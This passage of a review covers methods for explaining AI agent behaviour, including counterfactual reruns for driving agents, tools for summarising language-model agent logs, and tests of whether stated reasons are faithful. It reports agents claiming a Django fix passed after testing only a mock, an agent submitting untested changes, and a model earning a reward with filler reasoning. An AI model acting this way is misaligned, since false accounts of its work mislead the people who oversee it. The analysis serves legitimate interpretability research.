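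The causes CEMA found agreed with expert explanations in all four test scenarios. They stayed the same when the researchers added traffic, up to 20 vehicles and 180 features in the lane-change scenario, and CEMA could find them from far fewer than 100 continuations. However, the researchers wrote each question as code by hand, so they did not test whether CEMA could understand a passenger's question.

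In a two-stage study, 54 participants first watched animations of the four scenarios and explained the vehicle's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. The average rating was about 3.3. Human explanations scored significantly lower than CEMA's, by 0.22 points, when the page did not highlight which were CEMA's, but there was no significant difference when it did.

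Half of these 200 people answered questions about trust before reading any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 higher in the group that answered afterwards, compared with an estimated baseline of 1.53. This group had read both kinds of explanation, so the increase cannot be attributed to CEMA alone. The difference was statistically significant, but trust remained low, and several participants would have preferred more cautious driving. More trust is also not necessarily a good result, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the vehicle would do.

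### A language model that chooses the reruns

CEMA needs a probabilistic model of traffic and a list of features written in advance. Its successor, AXIS, leaves the choice of what to test to a language model. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. The language model can send four commands to the simulator:

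| Command | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| add | add([2, 68], [−3, 14]) | Puts in a new vehicle with this starting point and goal |
| remove | remove(1) | Runs the scenario without vehicle 1 |
| whatif | whatif(1, [turn], 40) | Makes vehicle 1 turn at step 40 |
| what | what(1, 40) | Reports what vehicle 1 was doing at step 40 |

Only the first three change anything. The "what" command looks up a fact in the original run or in a simulated one.

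AXIS first converts the log into text, including each vehicle's position and speed and the name of each manoeuvre, such as "change left". The language model also uses these names to instruct the simulator, which cannot carry out an instruction like "drive more carefully" unless someone has defined it. The language model then reads the user's question and chooses a command. The simulator runs it, with every other vehicle free to react, and returns the new movements and vehicle 0's rewards as text. The language model uses these results to write a provisional explanation. It can repeat this process for up to ten rounds, or stop earlier by replying "DONE". It then writes a final explanation based on all the information it has received.

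The researchers present AXIS as a computational version of the counterfactual effect size model, but AXIS doesn't calculate a correlation. CEMA uses 100 continuations for each comparison, while AXIS runs the simulation once for each command and uses the language model to judge how much the result matters. A targeted rerun can be more informative than a random one. But some of the vehicles use a planner based on random search, so a single rerun may also differ from the original by chance unless the random seed is fixed.

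### The lane change, with and without reruns

When a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left, a trace in the paper includes these four exchanges:

| Command | Result | What the language model inferred |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was moving right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
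| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1 changed lanes, which blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. This is close to the experts' account, in which vehicle 0 inferred that vehicle 1 was about to turn right and overtook it to avoid the delay.

Without reruns, GPT-4.1 instead explained that vehicle 1 had "completed a rightward lane change and moved ahead, creating space", and that vehicle 0 had used the opportunity. The log doesn't rule this out, because vehicle 1 did leave space in the left lane. But rerunning the simulation with the remove command gives evidence against it. With vehicle 1 gone, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, even though the left lane has at least as much space.

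The reruns support some of the model's inferences better than others. Vehicle 2 was giving way, but this does not establish that it had no influence, since a vehicle waiting at a junction can still make another driver cautious. A rerun without vehicle 2 would have tested this. An earlier version of the paper by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, from 2025, also includes an explanation by DeepSeek-R1, which wrote that the vehicle had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. The two reruns changed only vehicle 1, so they cannot show that avoiding it was the only reason.

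### Ten scenarios and five models

The full test used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five contained normal driving, two contained a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three contained a vehicle hidden from view. The researchers asked one to three questions about each scenario, 22 in all. They tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini, although the paper's list of models has o1 instead of o4-mini. Models with up to seven billion parameters failed because they copied text from the prompt instead of proposing useful commands.

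Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, did all the scoring. It rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing each explanation with an expert's description of the scenario. It also rated whether the explanation was detailed, satisfying, complete and helpful for deciding when to trust the vehicle, and the researchers combined these four ratings into one preference score. The table gives averages with their standard errors.

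| Model | Correctness, no reruns | Correctness, AXIS | Preference, no reruns | Preference, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 ± 0.27 | 3.23 ± 0.34 | 2.86 ± 0.14 | 2.50 ± 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 ± 0.22 | 3.18 ± 0.32 | 2.69 ± 0.14 | 3.49 ± 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 ± 0.34 | 3.59 ± 0.29 | 2.81 ± 0.15 | 2.36 ± 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 ± 0.33 | 4.23 ± 0.25 | 3.19 ± 0.20 | 3.15 ± 0.19 |
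| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 ± 0.31 | 4.00 ± 0.25 | 3.33 ± 0.20 | 3.37 ± 0.21 |

Correctness rose for all five models. The paper reports gains of 7.67% to 17.83%, but its table implies about 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for DeepSeek-V3. Each gain is less than twice its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent. The consistent increase across models is more persuasive than any single gain, though the models all answered the same questions. Preference clearly rose for only one model and fell noticeably for two.

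Claude also had to choose vehicle 0's final goal and next manoeuvre, each from four options, using the scenario's data with or without an explanation. Without an explanation, its accuracy was 0.56 ± 0.05 for goals and 0.53 ± 0.05 for manoeuvres.

| Model | Goal, no reruns | Goal, AXIS | Action, no reruns | Action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
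| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.10 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |

AXIS improved goal prediction for four models, but each gain was only a few answers. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.59 to 0.73, or from 13 to 16 correct answers out of 22. Llama's improvement in predicting the next manoeuvre, from 6 correct answers to 14, is the only change in the table larger than twice its standard error. Even this comparison may overstate the evidence, because questions about the same scenario share the same goal.

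Some explanations lowered Claude's scores below those it got with no explanation, which were 0.56 for goals and 0.53 for manoeuvres. Without reruns, explanations from four of the five models lowered the goal score. With AXIS, DeepSeek-R1's explanations still lowered it, and those from both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 lowered the manoeuvre score. Llama's explanations without reruns reduced Claude's manoeuvre score to 0.27, about what it would have scored by guessing. Reruns raised that score to 0.64, but most of the increase only brought Claude back to its score with no explanation.

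Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the low score of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correctness of the five models with AXIS, and the researchers link this to its neglect of "remove" and "whatif", the commands the other models used most. But DeepSeek-V3 was also the least correct without reruns, and it gained more from AXIS than three of the others.

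### A language model as the judge

Claude sometimes judged explanations by different standards than a passenger would. The researchers read its reasons and found that it often gave explanations low preference scores for lacking exact times or distances. The prompt had told the models to leave out such raw data, which people might find unnecessary. Claude penalized Llama most because Llama's prompt also asked for brevity. The drops in preference scores may therefore be a poor guide to what people would like.

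The correctness scores have a firmer basis because Claude could compare the explanations with an expert's description. But in one scenario, the expert described vehicle 0 as moving left, although it moves to the right lane to prepare for a right turn. Claude could have marked down a correct explanation for contradicting that description.

Like the experts who scored SySLLM's summaries, a language model may share the explainer's assumptions, for example that drivers behave sensibly. Testing with people would show whether the explanations help their intended readers, though it would not remove every shared assumption.

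The researchers reply that studies with people are expensive and hard to control, that driving is familiar enough for a language model to judge, and that earlier work found it feasible to use language models to evaluate explanations. They accept that this earlier work is preliminary and that language models are biased judges, especially of preference. They call for a study with people to check the scores.

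### Scores from the best round

AXIS produces a provisional explanation in every round, and the published scores come from the round with the best combination of preference and correctness. The model without reruns had only one attempt. AXIS could therefore score higher because it had more chances, even if the reruns were useless. A real user could not select the best round this way, because the correctness score requires an expert who already knows the answer.

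The 2025 version also gives results for each scenario averaged over all rounds. Weighting these by the number of questions gives the last column:

| Model | No reruns | AXIS, best round | AXIS, average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 |

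Without the selection, the gain in correctness almost disappears for Llama and becomes a small loss for DeepSeek-R1. It shrinks by more than half for o4-mini and remains for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's average is higher than its best-round score, which can happen because the best round is chosen partly on preference. The average is a harsh measure for AXIS because it includes explanations from early rounds, when the model had seen few reruns. The fairest comparison would use the final explanation, the one a user receives.

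More rounds did not always help. Scores dropped in the seventh round, when Llama tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and base its whole explanation on the result. Scores mostly recovered in the next round. Most models stopped well before the limit, after about five rounds on average.

The researchers' choice of inputs may also have raised the scores slightly. They used three of the same ten scenarios to measure how much each type of input, such as the road layout or the list of manoeuvres, added to correctness, and wrote the prompts accordingly.

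### Vehicles that break the rules or are out of sight

In one scenario, vehicle 1 slows down at a crossroads as if it were waiting to turn left. Vehicle 0 begins its own turn, vehicle 1 suddenly drives straight on, and they collide. A good explanation of the collision would cite vehicle 1's change of behaviour, but the language models' explanations mostly left it out and focused on vehicle 0. The models never proposed a rerun in which a vehicle was forced to act irrationally, so Gyevnár and colleagues think the explanations assumed that everyone follows the rules of the road.

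The language models also did badly with hidden vehicles, even though their prompts included a warning that some vehicles might be hidden. In one case, a building blocks vehicle 0's view to the left. Vehicle 0 sees vehicle 1 stop on the main road for no visible reason, infers that another vehicle is coming from behind the building, and stops too. The models either missed hidden causes like this one or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden.

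Reruns are less helpful here because the cause is partly something vehicle 0 believes. If removing vehicle 1 made vehicle 0 drive on, a language model could correctly conclude that vehicle 1 mattered but miss that it mattered because vehicle 1's stopping was a clue. Testing that would require changing what vehicle 0 infers without changing the traffic, and none of the four commands does this.

The researchers attribute these failures to the language models and add that irrational behaviour and hidden objects are hard for any decision-making system. Someone investigating an accident would need the explanations to work in these cases. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current one might well select more useful reruns.

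Claude's scores do not show the problem clearly. A scenario with an erratic driver and one with a hidden parked car had the highest correctness, about 4.2 each, averaged over all rounds and models. The expert description of the erratic-driver scenario starts with vehicle 0 staying in its lane because that was the most efficient route, and only then covers the erratic driver. An explanation that left the driver out could still match much of that description.

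### From a verbal description to a rerun

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines a language model with a simulator, but it first works out what kind of explanation the user wants. It is designed for industrial control. The test agent is a neural network that sets the voltage of two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. It has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels, but each pump affects both, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

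The system uses GPT-4.1 in five roles. A coordinator reads the question and picks a tool, and an explainer puts the tool's results into words. When the tool needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests repairs. The tools cover three kinds of question:

- Which measurements influenced this action most?
- What rewards does the agent expect from it, and when?
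- What would have happened if the agent had acted differently?

Answers to the last kind come from reruns, and the user can describe the alternative in ordinary words. For "more conservative" or "more aggressive" behaviour, the system alters the agent's original voltages aₜ to

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁),

where b is the new voltage. A value of α below 1 means conservative and above 1 means aggressive. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 4 volts to 6 and keeps it there. With α = 0.5, the voltage goes from 4 to 5 and then 5.5. With α = 1.5, it jumps to 7 and then falls back to 5.5. This gives "conservative" a precise meaning, but not necessarily the user's. An operator might call a controller conservative because it keeps the tanks well below overflowing, which could require a sudden change of voltage.

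Users can also ask for a different control rule. In one example, a user asked what would happen if each pump switched between 8 volts and 1 volt depending on the error in one tank. The coder wrote this rule, the simulator ran it for 200 seconds, and the explainer reported that it made one tank drop below its target and the other overshoot.

The coordinator chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its prompt included a few examples, and for 96.6% when it did not. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. The researchers wrote the questions, and real operators might phrase theirs less clearly. For ten requested control rules, each tested seven times, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

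AXIS can change the traffic in its reruns to find out what makes vehicle 0 act differently, whereas TalkToAgent replaces the agent's own actions to find out whether the alternative would have worked better. Liu and colleagues did the same with their policy graphs. To show what led to the agent's choice, TalkToAgent uses its first tool, which estimates the influence of each measurement from the neural network without rerunning the simulation.

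Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations themselves, without participants. Some of their examples draw broad conclusions from a single rerun. In one, the simulator held the pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds, and the tanks drifted away from their targets. GPT-4.1 concluded that the original controller was better at keeping the system stable, although the rerun had shown only that it was better than one fixed pair of voltages.

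## Summarising the logs of language-model agents

The log of a language-model agent is already text. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model a task and tools, runs its commands and returns the results. An agent that repairs software, for example, may search files, edit them and run tests over dozens of turns. Each turn can add three kinds of text to the log: an observation (the result of the last command), a thought (what the model wrote before acting) and an action (the next command).

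These logs need no captioner, but agents such as Claude Code and Codex can work for hours or days, so their logs are too long for most people to read. Recursive summarising, as in SySLLM, would shorten them but might lose rare details.

The thoughts also contain the agent's own account of its work, which a summariser can copy without checking. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which a team of agents tried to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agents could not get Django's tests to run, so they wrote a small imitation of the faulty component, tested their fix on the imitation and reported that the test passed. The summary "the agents tested the fix and it worked" would match their report, although they never tested the fix on Django itself.

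### Labelling passages from a codebook

Gao and colleagues' system, Act·ONOMY, starts from a codebook, a fixed list of categories for labelling text. It has ten broad actions, such as planning, executing and reflecting, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow "leaf" categories. The system processes a log in six steps:

1. It splits the log into turns, and each turn into observation, thought and action.
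2. A language model picks out passages in the thoughts and actions that indicate a behaviour.
3. The model labels each passage at all three levels, or proposes a new category if none fits.
4. For ambiguous passages, it consults a library of cases that people have already decided.
5. The system counts the labels, divides the run into sessions and writes a summary of each session.
6. It presents the counts, summaries and labels together, with the exact words behind every label.

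A reader who doubts a label can therefore check the passage, which isn't possible with SySLLM's summaries. But the session summaries are still free text, and a label based on a thought may record only what the agent intended to do.

The codebook is based on 565 sentences from 20 research papers in which researchers described what their agents do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions may emphasise what an agent is designed to do and omit behaviour that appears only in its logs.

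### Two attempts at a repair

In one case study, the system summarised two runs of SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix reported bugs in public software.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | yes | no |
| Turns | 10 | 16 |
| Labels | 33 | 53 |
| Labels for reasoning | 9 | 22 |
| Labels for executing | 9 | 14 |
| Sessions | locate the bug; patch it; verify the fix; submit | search; dead end; second dead end; find the correct file; patch, recover and submit |

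The list of sessions is already a useful summary, and the labels add a detail about how the second run ended. The agent wrote that it had applied its changes, that testing them would be prudent, and that it could not run a Django server. It submitted the changes anyway.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern in four of 16 failed runs and one of 16 successful ones. If the pattern had nothing to do with failure, a gap at least this wide would still occur about a third of the time. They found somewhat better evidence that failed runs end with more reflection. It made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, although its share over whole runs was about the same in both groups.

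### Agreement on the labels

These counts are reliable only if the labels are. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct agreement for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last row of the table uses a similar measure for three labellers.

| Labellers | Action | Sub-action | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 90 passages | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
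| Human labels against each of three models, 36 passages | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| The three models with one another, 523 passages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the leaf categories, they agreed with one another much more than two people did, but they agreed with human labels no better than people agreed among themselves. The models' agreement with one another may only reflect similar ways of interpreting text. The last row also covers only passages that all three models selected.

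The broad counts are therefore fairly dependable, but claims based on leaf categories, such as "submit anyway", are not. The quotations make that claim convincing for the second run, but counting it across 32 runs depends on the least reliable labels.

### Learning a diagram from the logs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) turns logs into a diagram similar to a policy graph. The test agent looks for security weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable computers. It made 20 attempts on each of 12 machines, and ATLAS learned one diagram per machine.

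A language model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels each step with one action category and one result category. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labelled runs as a tree that branches wherever they differ. It merges two points in the tree if what follows them is similar, and calculates how often the agent took each path from one point to the next.

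Alergia can keep steps with the same label apart if they lead to different behaviour, whereas a graph that groups steps by label alone would merge them. For example, it could split the delivery robot's corridor into "already charged" and "not yet charged" without anyone having named that distinction. With 20 runs, though, it can detect only large differences.

In one diagram, when the agent found a weakness it could exploit, it did so immediately 30% of the time and explored further first the rest of the time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it took these unnecessary steps.

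The full diagrams are too large to serve as explanations, so ATLAS shortens them in one of two ways:

- It keeps the shortest routes from the start to success and removes loops. This reduced one diagram from 57 states to 7.
- It keeps only the most probable moves from each state, removes states that cannot lead to success, and merges states that loop back to one another. This reduced another diagram from 41 states to 7.

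The second method partly hid an important step, reading a particular file, inside a merged group of exploratory steps. Both methods also work backwards from success, so they remove much of the evidence about failure. The full diagrams show that the agent often produced badly formed commands, which someone supervising it would want to know.

### Tests with language models as readers

Neither Act·ONOMY's session summaries nor ATLAS's short diagrams have evidence from human readers behind them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies. So far, they have tested whether knowledge from the diagrams helps weaker language models do the same task. Each model made 60 attempts with each kind of help:

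| Help given | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
| Summary of two or three steps | 5 | 7 |
| Longer written guide | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time, based on the diagram | 17 | 23 |

The written summaries helped the larger model but made little difference to the smaller one, which seems to have struggled to keep its place in a list of instructions. Both did best when software tracked their position in the diagram and suggested only the next step.

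This measures whether a text gives good instructions, not whether it describes the agent faithfully. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the short summaries and the longer guides, and may have added its own knowledge. An accurate account of the first agent's bad habits would probably have helped less.

### The model, the task and the harness

A habit seen in an agent's logs may come from the model, the task or the harness. Gao and colleagues compared 100 logs from each of three agents. "Executing" made up 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, though both agents repair software. AG2, which was solving maths problems, had the largest share of "evaluating" labels, at 13.6%. Its logs also contained instructions to verify answers, so this share may be weak evidence about the underlying model.

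In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to separate these influences. They collected 345,667 logs and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. A language model labelled every step with Act·ONOMY's categories. The labels gave 211 measures of what agents do, such as how often planning follows reflection. A word-counting program added 107 measures of how they write.

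For each measure y, the researchers fitted

y = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder,

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. They then applied three tests in turn:

| Test | Measures left, out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of a model's runs on one kind of task give similar values | 179 |
| Differences between models carry over from one kind of task to another | 118 |
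| At least 10% of the remaining variation lies between models | 79 |

The 79 measures consist of 31 of the 211 measures of action (15%) and 48 of the 107 measures of wording (45%). A model's way of writing is therefore easier to recognise across settings than its way of working. The actions that seem characteristic of a model mostly concern planning and reasoning. Some models state a plan at almost every step, while others plan once and then run a long series of commands.

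The overall shares of executing and evaluating did not pass all three tests, so the differences between SWE-agent, HyperAgent and AG2 in those two categories are weak evidence about the models behind them.

Even for a measure that passed, a model's average does little to predict a single run. For the share of planning, 24% of the remaining variation was between models and 76% was between runs of the same model, so "this model plans a lot" describes an average over many logs.

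The method treats a harness as having the same effect on every model, so it would miss a harness that made one model plan more and another less. Some developers also hide most of their models' reasoning, which could make those models appear to plan less. The labels are a bigger concern. On 56 steps, agreement between the labelling model and a person had a kappa of only 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. If the labelling model labelled a confident style as planning, models could appear to differ in how much they plan when they do not.

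Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Models that described themselves as conscientious were hardly more likely to state plans (a correlation of 0.12, not statistically significant), so a model's description of itself is no substitute for reading its logs.

### Stated reasons as the "why"

A thought in a log is more likely to be the reason for an action than a questionnaire answer is, because the model writes it just before acting and it may influence what comes next. SWE-agent submitted untested changes after remarking that it could not run a Django server, but it might have done the same with a server available, so the remark may not be the complete explanation it appears to be.

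A claim that a particular observation led to an agent's next step is easier to test for a language-model agent than for a game-playing agent. The model generates each step from the text in its context, so someone with access to the model can cut the log off just before the decision, change that observation and have the model generate the step again. Repeating this a few times would allow for chance. The tester would need the original environment only to continue the run. Act·ONOMY and ATLAS describe recorded behaviour and include no such test.

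Research on explanations that models give after answering suggests that the test is worth doing. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni and colleagues estimated how much each word of a multiple-choice question influenced a model's answer, and how much it influenced the explanation that followed. They ranked the words by influence in both cases and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

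ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. With four words, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1.

For one Llama model on one set of questions, the average score was only 0.18. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the worst of the five averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Training the model to prefer higher-scoring explanations raised the average to 0.21. However, another way of estimating the words' influence gave an average of 0.42 before any training, and gains under one method mostly did not carry over to another, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

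Three people also rated a sample of explanations for plausibility. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after, so readers could not see the change in what the explanations drew on. The study did not test whether the explanations were more useful.

### Rewarding faithful reasons

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) study the reasons a model gives before acting. The model, mainly Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. A version trained to decide immediately made better decisions than the version that reasoned first, but it gave no reasons.

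The reasoning contributed to the decision. Before the reasoning began, a classifier using the model's internal activity predicted the decision only slightly better than one using the conversation alone (0.66 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the end of the reasoning, the first classifier's score was 0.98.

Mendi and Bent then tried to make the decision depend more on the reasoning. A correct decision earned 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus did not increase this dependence or make the reasoning more faithful.

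A control experiment suggests why. When the researchers replaced the missing reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. Interrupting the reasoning pushed the model towards speaking almost every time, as it does without any reasoning. The model could therefore earn the bonus by relying on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content. The content did have a modest effect on decisions compared with filler.

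Training with the bonus raised the stated reasons' agreement with the correct reason for speaking from 0.38 to 0.47, and training that rewarded only correct decisions raised it to 0.43. A summary that quoted these reasons would sound more accurate, but the evidence does not show that the reasons had become more faithful.

A more specific reward has worked in question answering. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late and the model now says Jordan wants to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The model earns a reward when it mentions an insertion that changed its answer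 or leaves out one that didn't.

This raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as high as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions not used in training. But training on random words helped only one of the two models with phrases that suggest the user's opinion, and only slightly. In a separate experiment, models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers, but still seldom mentioned those insertions when explaining the answers.

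Cheah and colleagues reward a model for naming a particular influence they have tested, while Mendi and Bent reward it for depending on its reasoning in general. This difference may explain the different results, though the tasks also differ.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) reward a driving model for consistency between its visual input, its written reasoning and its planned path. They first examined 200 driving scenes and found that further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to detect contradictions, such as a plan to slow down followed by a path that speeds up, and used its judgments as a reward. Compared with a model rewarded only for accurate paths, the share of fully consistent outputs was higher (61% versus 43%), but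 the error in the planned path was also about 4% higher.

The researchers used Google's Gemini both to label the second model's training data and to judge the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. In a harder test, they edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard in five scenes, compared with three for each rival model. Foutter and colleagues also point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, because a model could pass every check and still choose its path without using the text.

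## What tests with people have measured

The main difference between tests with people is whether readers give their opinion of a summary or answer questions about the agent itself. Answers about the agent can be marked right or wrong. This matters because readers can like a summary, and feel well informed by it, without having learned anything true about the agent.

### What each kind of question can show

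Here is a sample question for each measure, using the delivery robot from earlier sections:

| Measure | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | From 1 to 5, how far do you agree that this summary has enough detail about the robot's behaviour? |
| Preference | Which of these two summaries of the robot is more helpful? |
| Recognition | Which of these three videos shows the robot in the summary? |
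| Next action | The robot is in the corridor with a parcel and a low battery. What will it do next? |
| Goal | Is this robot trying to deliver quickly, to save energy or to keep away from people? |
| Finding faults | In which situations will this robot fail to deliver? |
| Joint performance | How many parcels can you and the robot deliver in ten minutes? |

Researchers often measure satisfaction by adapting a questionnaire that Hoffman and others proposed in 2018. For example, in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked people whether they "got an idea of the agents' strategies" from watching videos. Such ratings indicate whether people would be willing to use a summary, which matters because an accurate summary doesn't help someone who won't read it. But readers can't tell whether a summary has enough detail unless they know what it leaves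 out.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say that ratings may depend on who takes part and how researchers phrase each question. They want researchers to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. Preferences have the same weakness as ratings, and they also depend on what a summary is compared with, since people would prefer almost any readable summary to a list of 32 conditions.

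A recognition test shows only whether a text fits one agent better than the others in the test. The text might fit an agent outside the test just as well.

People's predictions of an agent's next action are easy to score, because researchers only have to run the agent. However, Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person could predict single steps well and still not know what the agent is doing overall. The test also can't be used with explanations that name the next action, because they give away the answer.

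Researchers test whether people can identify an agent's goal by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards, so that the correct answer is known. This would be a hard test for a system like SySLLM, whose prompt includes the official aim of the game. The language model might write that an agent was trying to win even when given the logs of one trained to lose. Sub-goals, such as reaching the charging point, fall between the next action and the final goal, but researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal.

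To test whether people can find an agent's faults, researchers need an agent with a fault they already know about. Researchers can also ask people which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people may assume an updated agent has improved, so tests of how people judge updates should include some updates that made the agent worse.

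Joint performance is closest to what an employer would care about, but a person and a robot may work well together without any explanation, so a comparison group is essential. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava et al., 2026) provides related evidence. It describes agents trained with the help of written rules, and in three studies those rules significantly improved people's performance on tasks.

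### Chance and easy wrong answers

With three videos to choose from, guessing gives an average score of 33%. This is a fair yardstick only if all three videos are equally believable. In the recognition test by Admoni and colleagues, one of the three Unlock agents moved at random, which most people could probably see within seconds. Suppose that the wrong videos always show the other two agents, and that a reader can spot the random agent but cannot tell the trained ones apart:

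| Agent in the summary | Videos the reader has to guess between | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 2 | 50% |
| Short-sighted | 2 | 50% |
| Random | 1 | 100% |
| Average | – | 67% |

This reader scores twice the guessing rate but has learned nothing that would help someone choose between the trained agents. A common correction for guessing is

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate).

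The reader's 67%, corrected for guessing, becomes 0.5 if the guessing rate is set at 33%, but 0 if it is set at 67% to account for the easy video. If the researchers replaced the random agent with a third trained agent that had similar habits, the same reader would score 33%.

In a large study, scores only modestly above the guessing rate can also be statistically significant. When 96 people answer a question with three options, a score of about 43% is already significantly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

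*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man from explanations of single moments. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different goal, which was to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw the explanations and chose among the four goals. Guessing would give 25%, and an easy answer inflated the actual score.

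One type of explanation described, in text and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. People who saw it identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time. But only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time and averaged just under 30% for the other three.

People's preference for one answer can also distort scores. With another explanation, a sentence describing the agent's next action, people identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all questions, regardless of the agent. Choosing it that often at random would have identified the survival agent 36% of the time, so the sentence probably helped much less than a comparison with the 25% chance rate suggests.

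Scores for predicting an agent's next action can also mislead. If a robot drives straight ahead in 80% of its steps, a person who always answers "straight ahead" will score 80%. The same person would score zero if tested only on the moments when the robot turns. A prediction score therefore means little unless the researchers report how they chose the moments and how well people predicted without an explanation.

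### The cases side by side

The table covers the main systems from earlier sections, including those that no outside readers have tested.

| Work | Environment | Baseline | Who judged | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah | Part inspection, grid world, cart-pole | None | No outside judges | Sample answers only | No test of readers |
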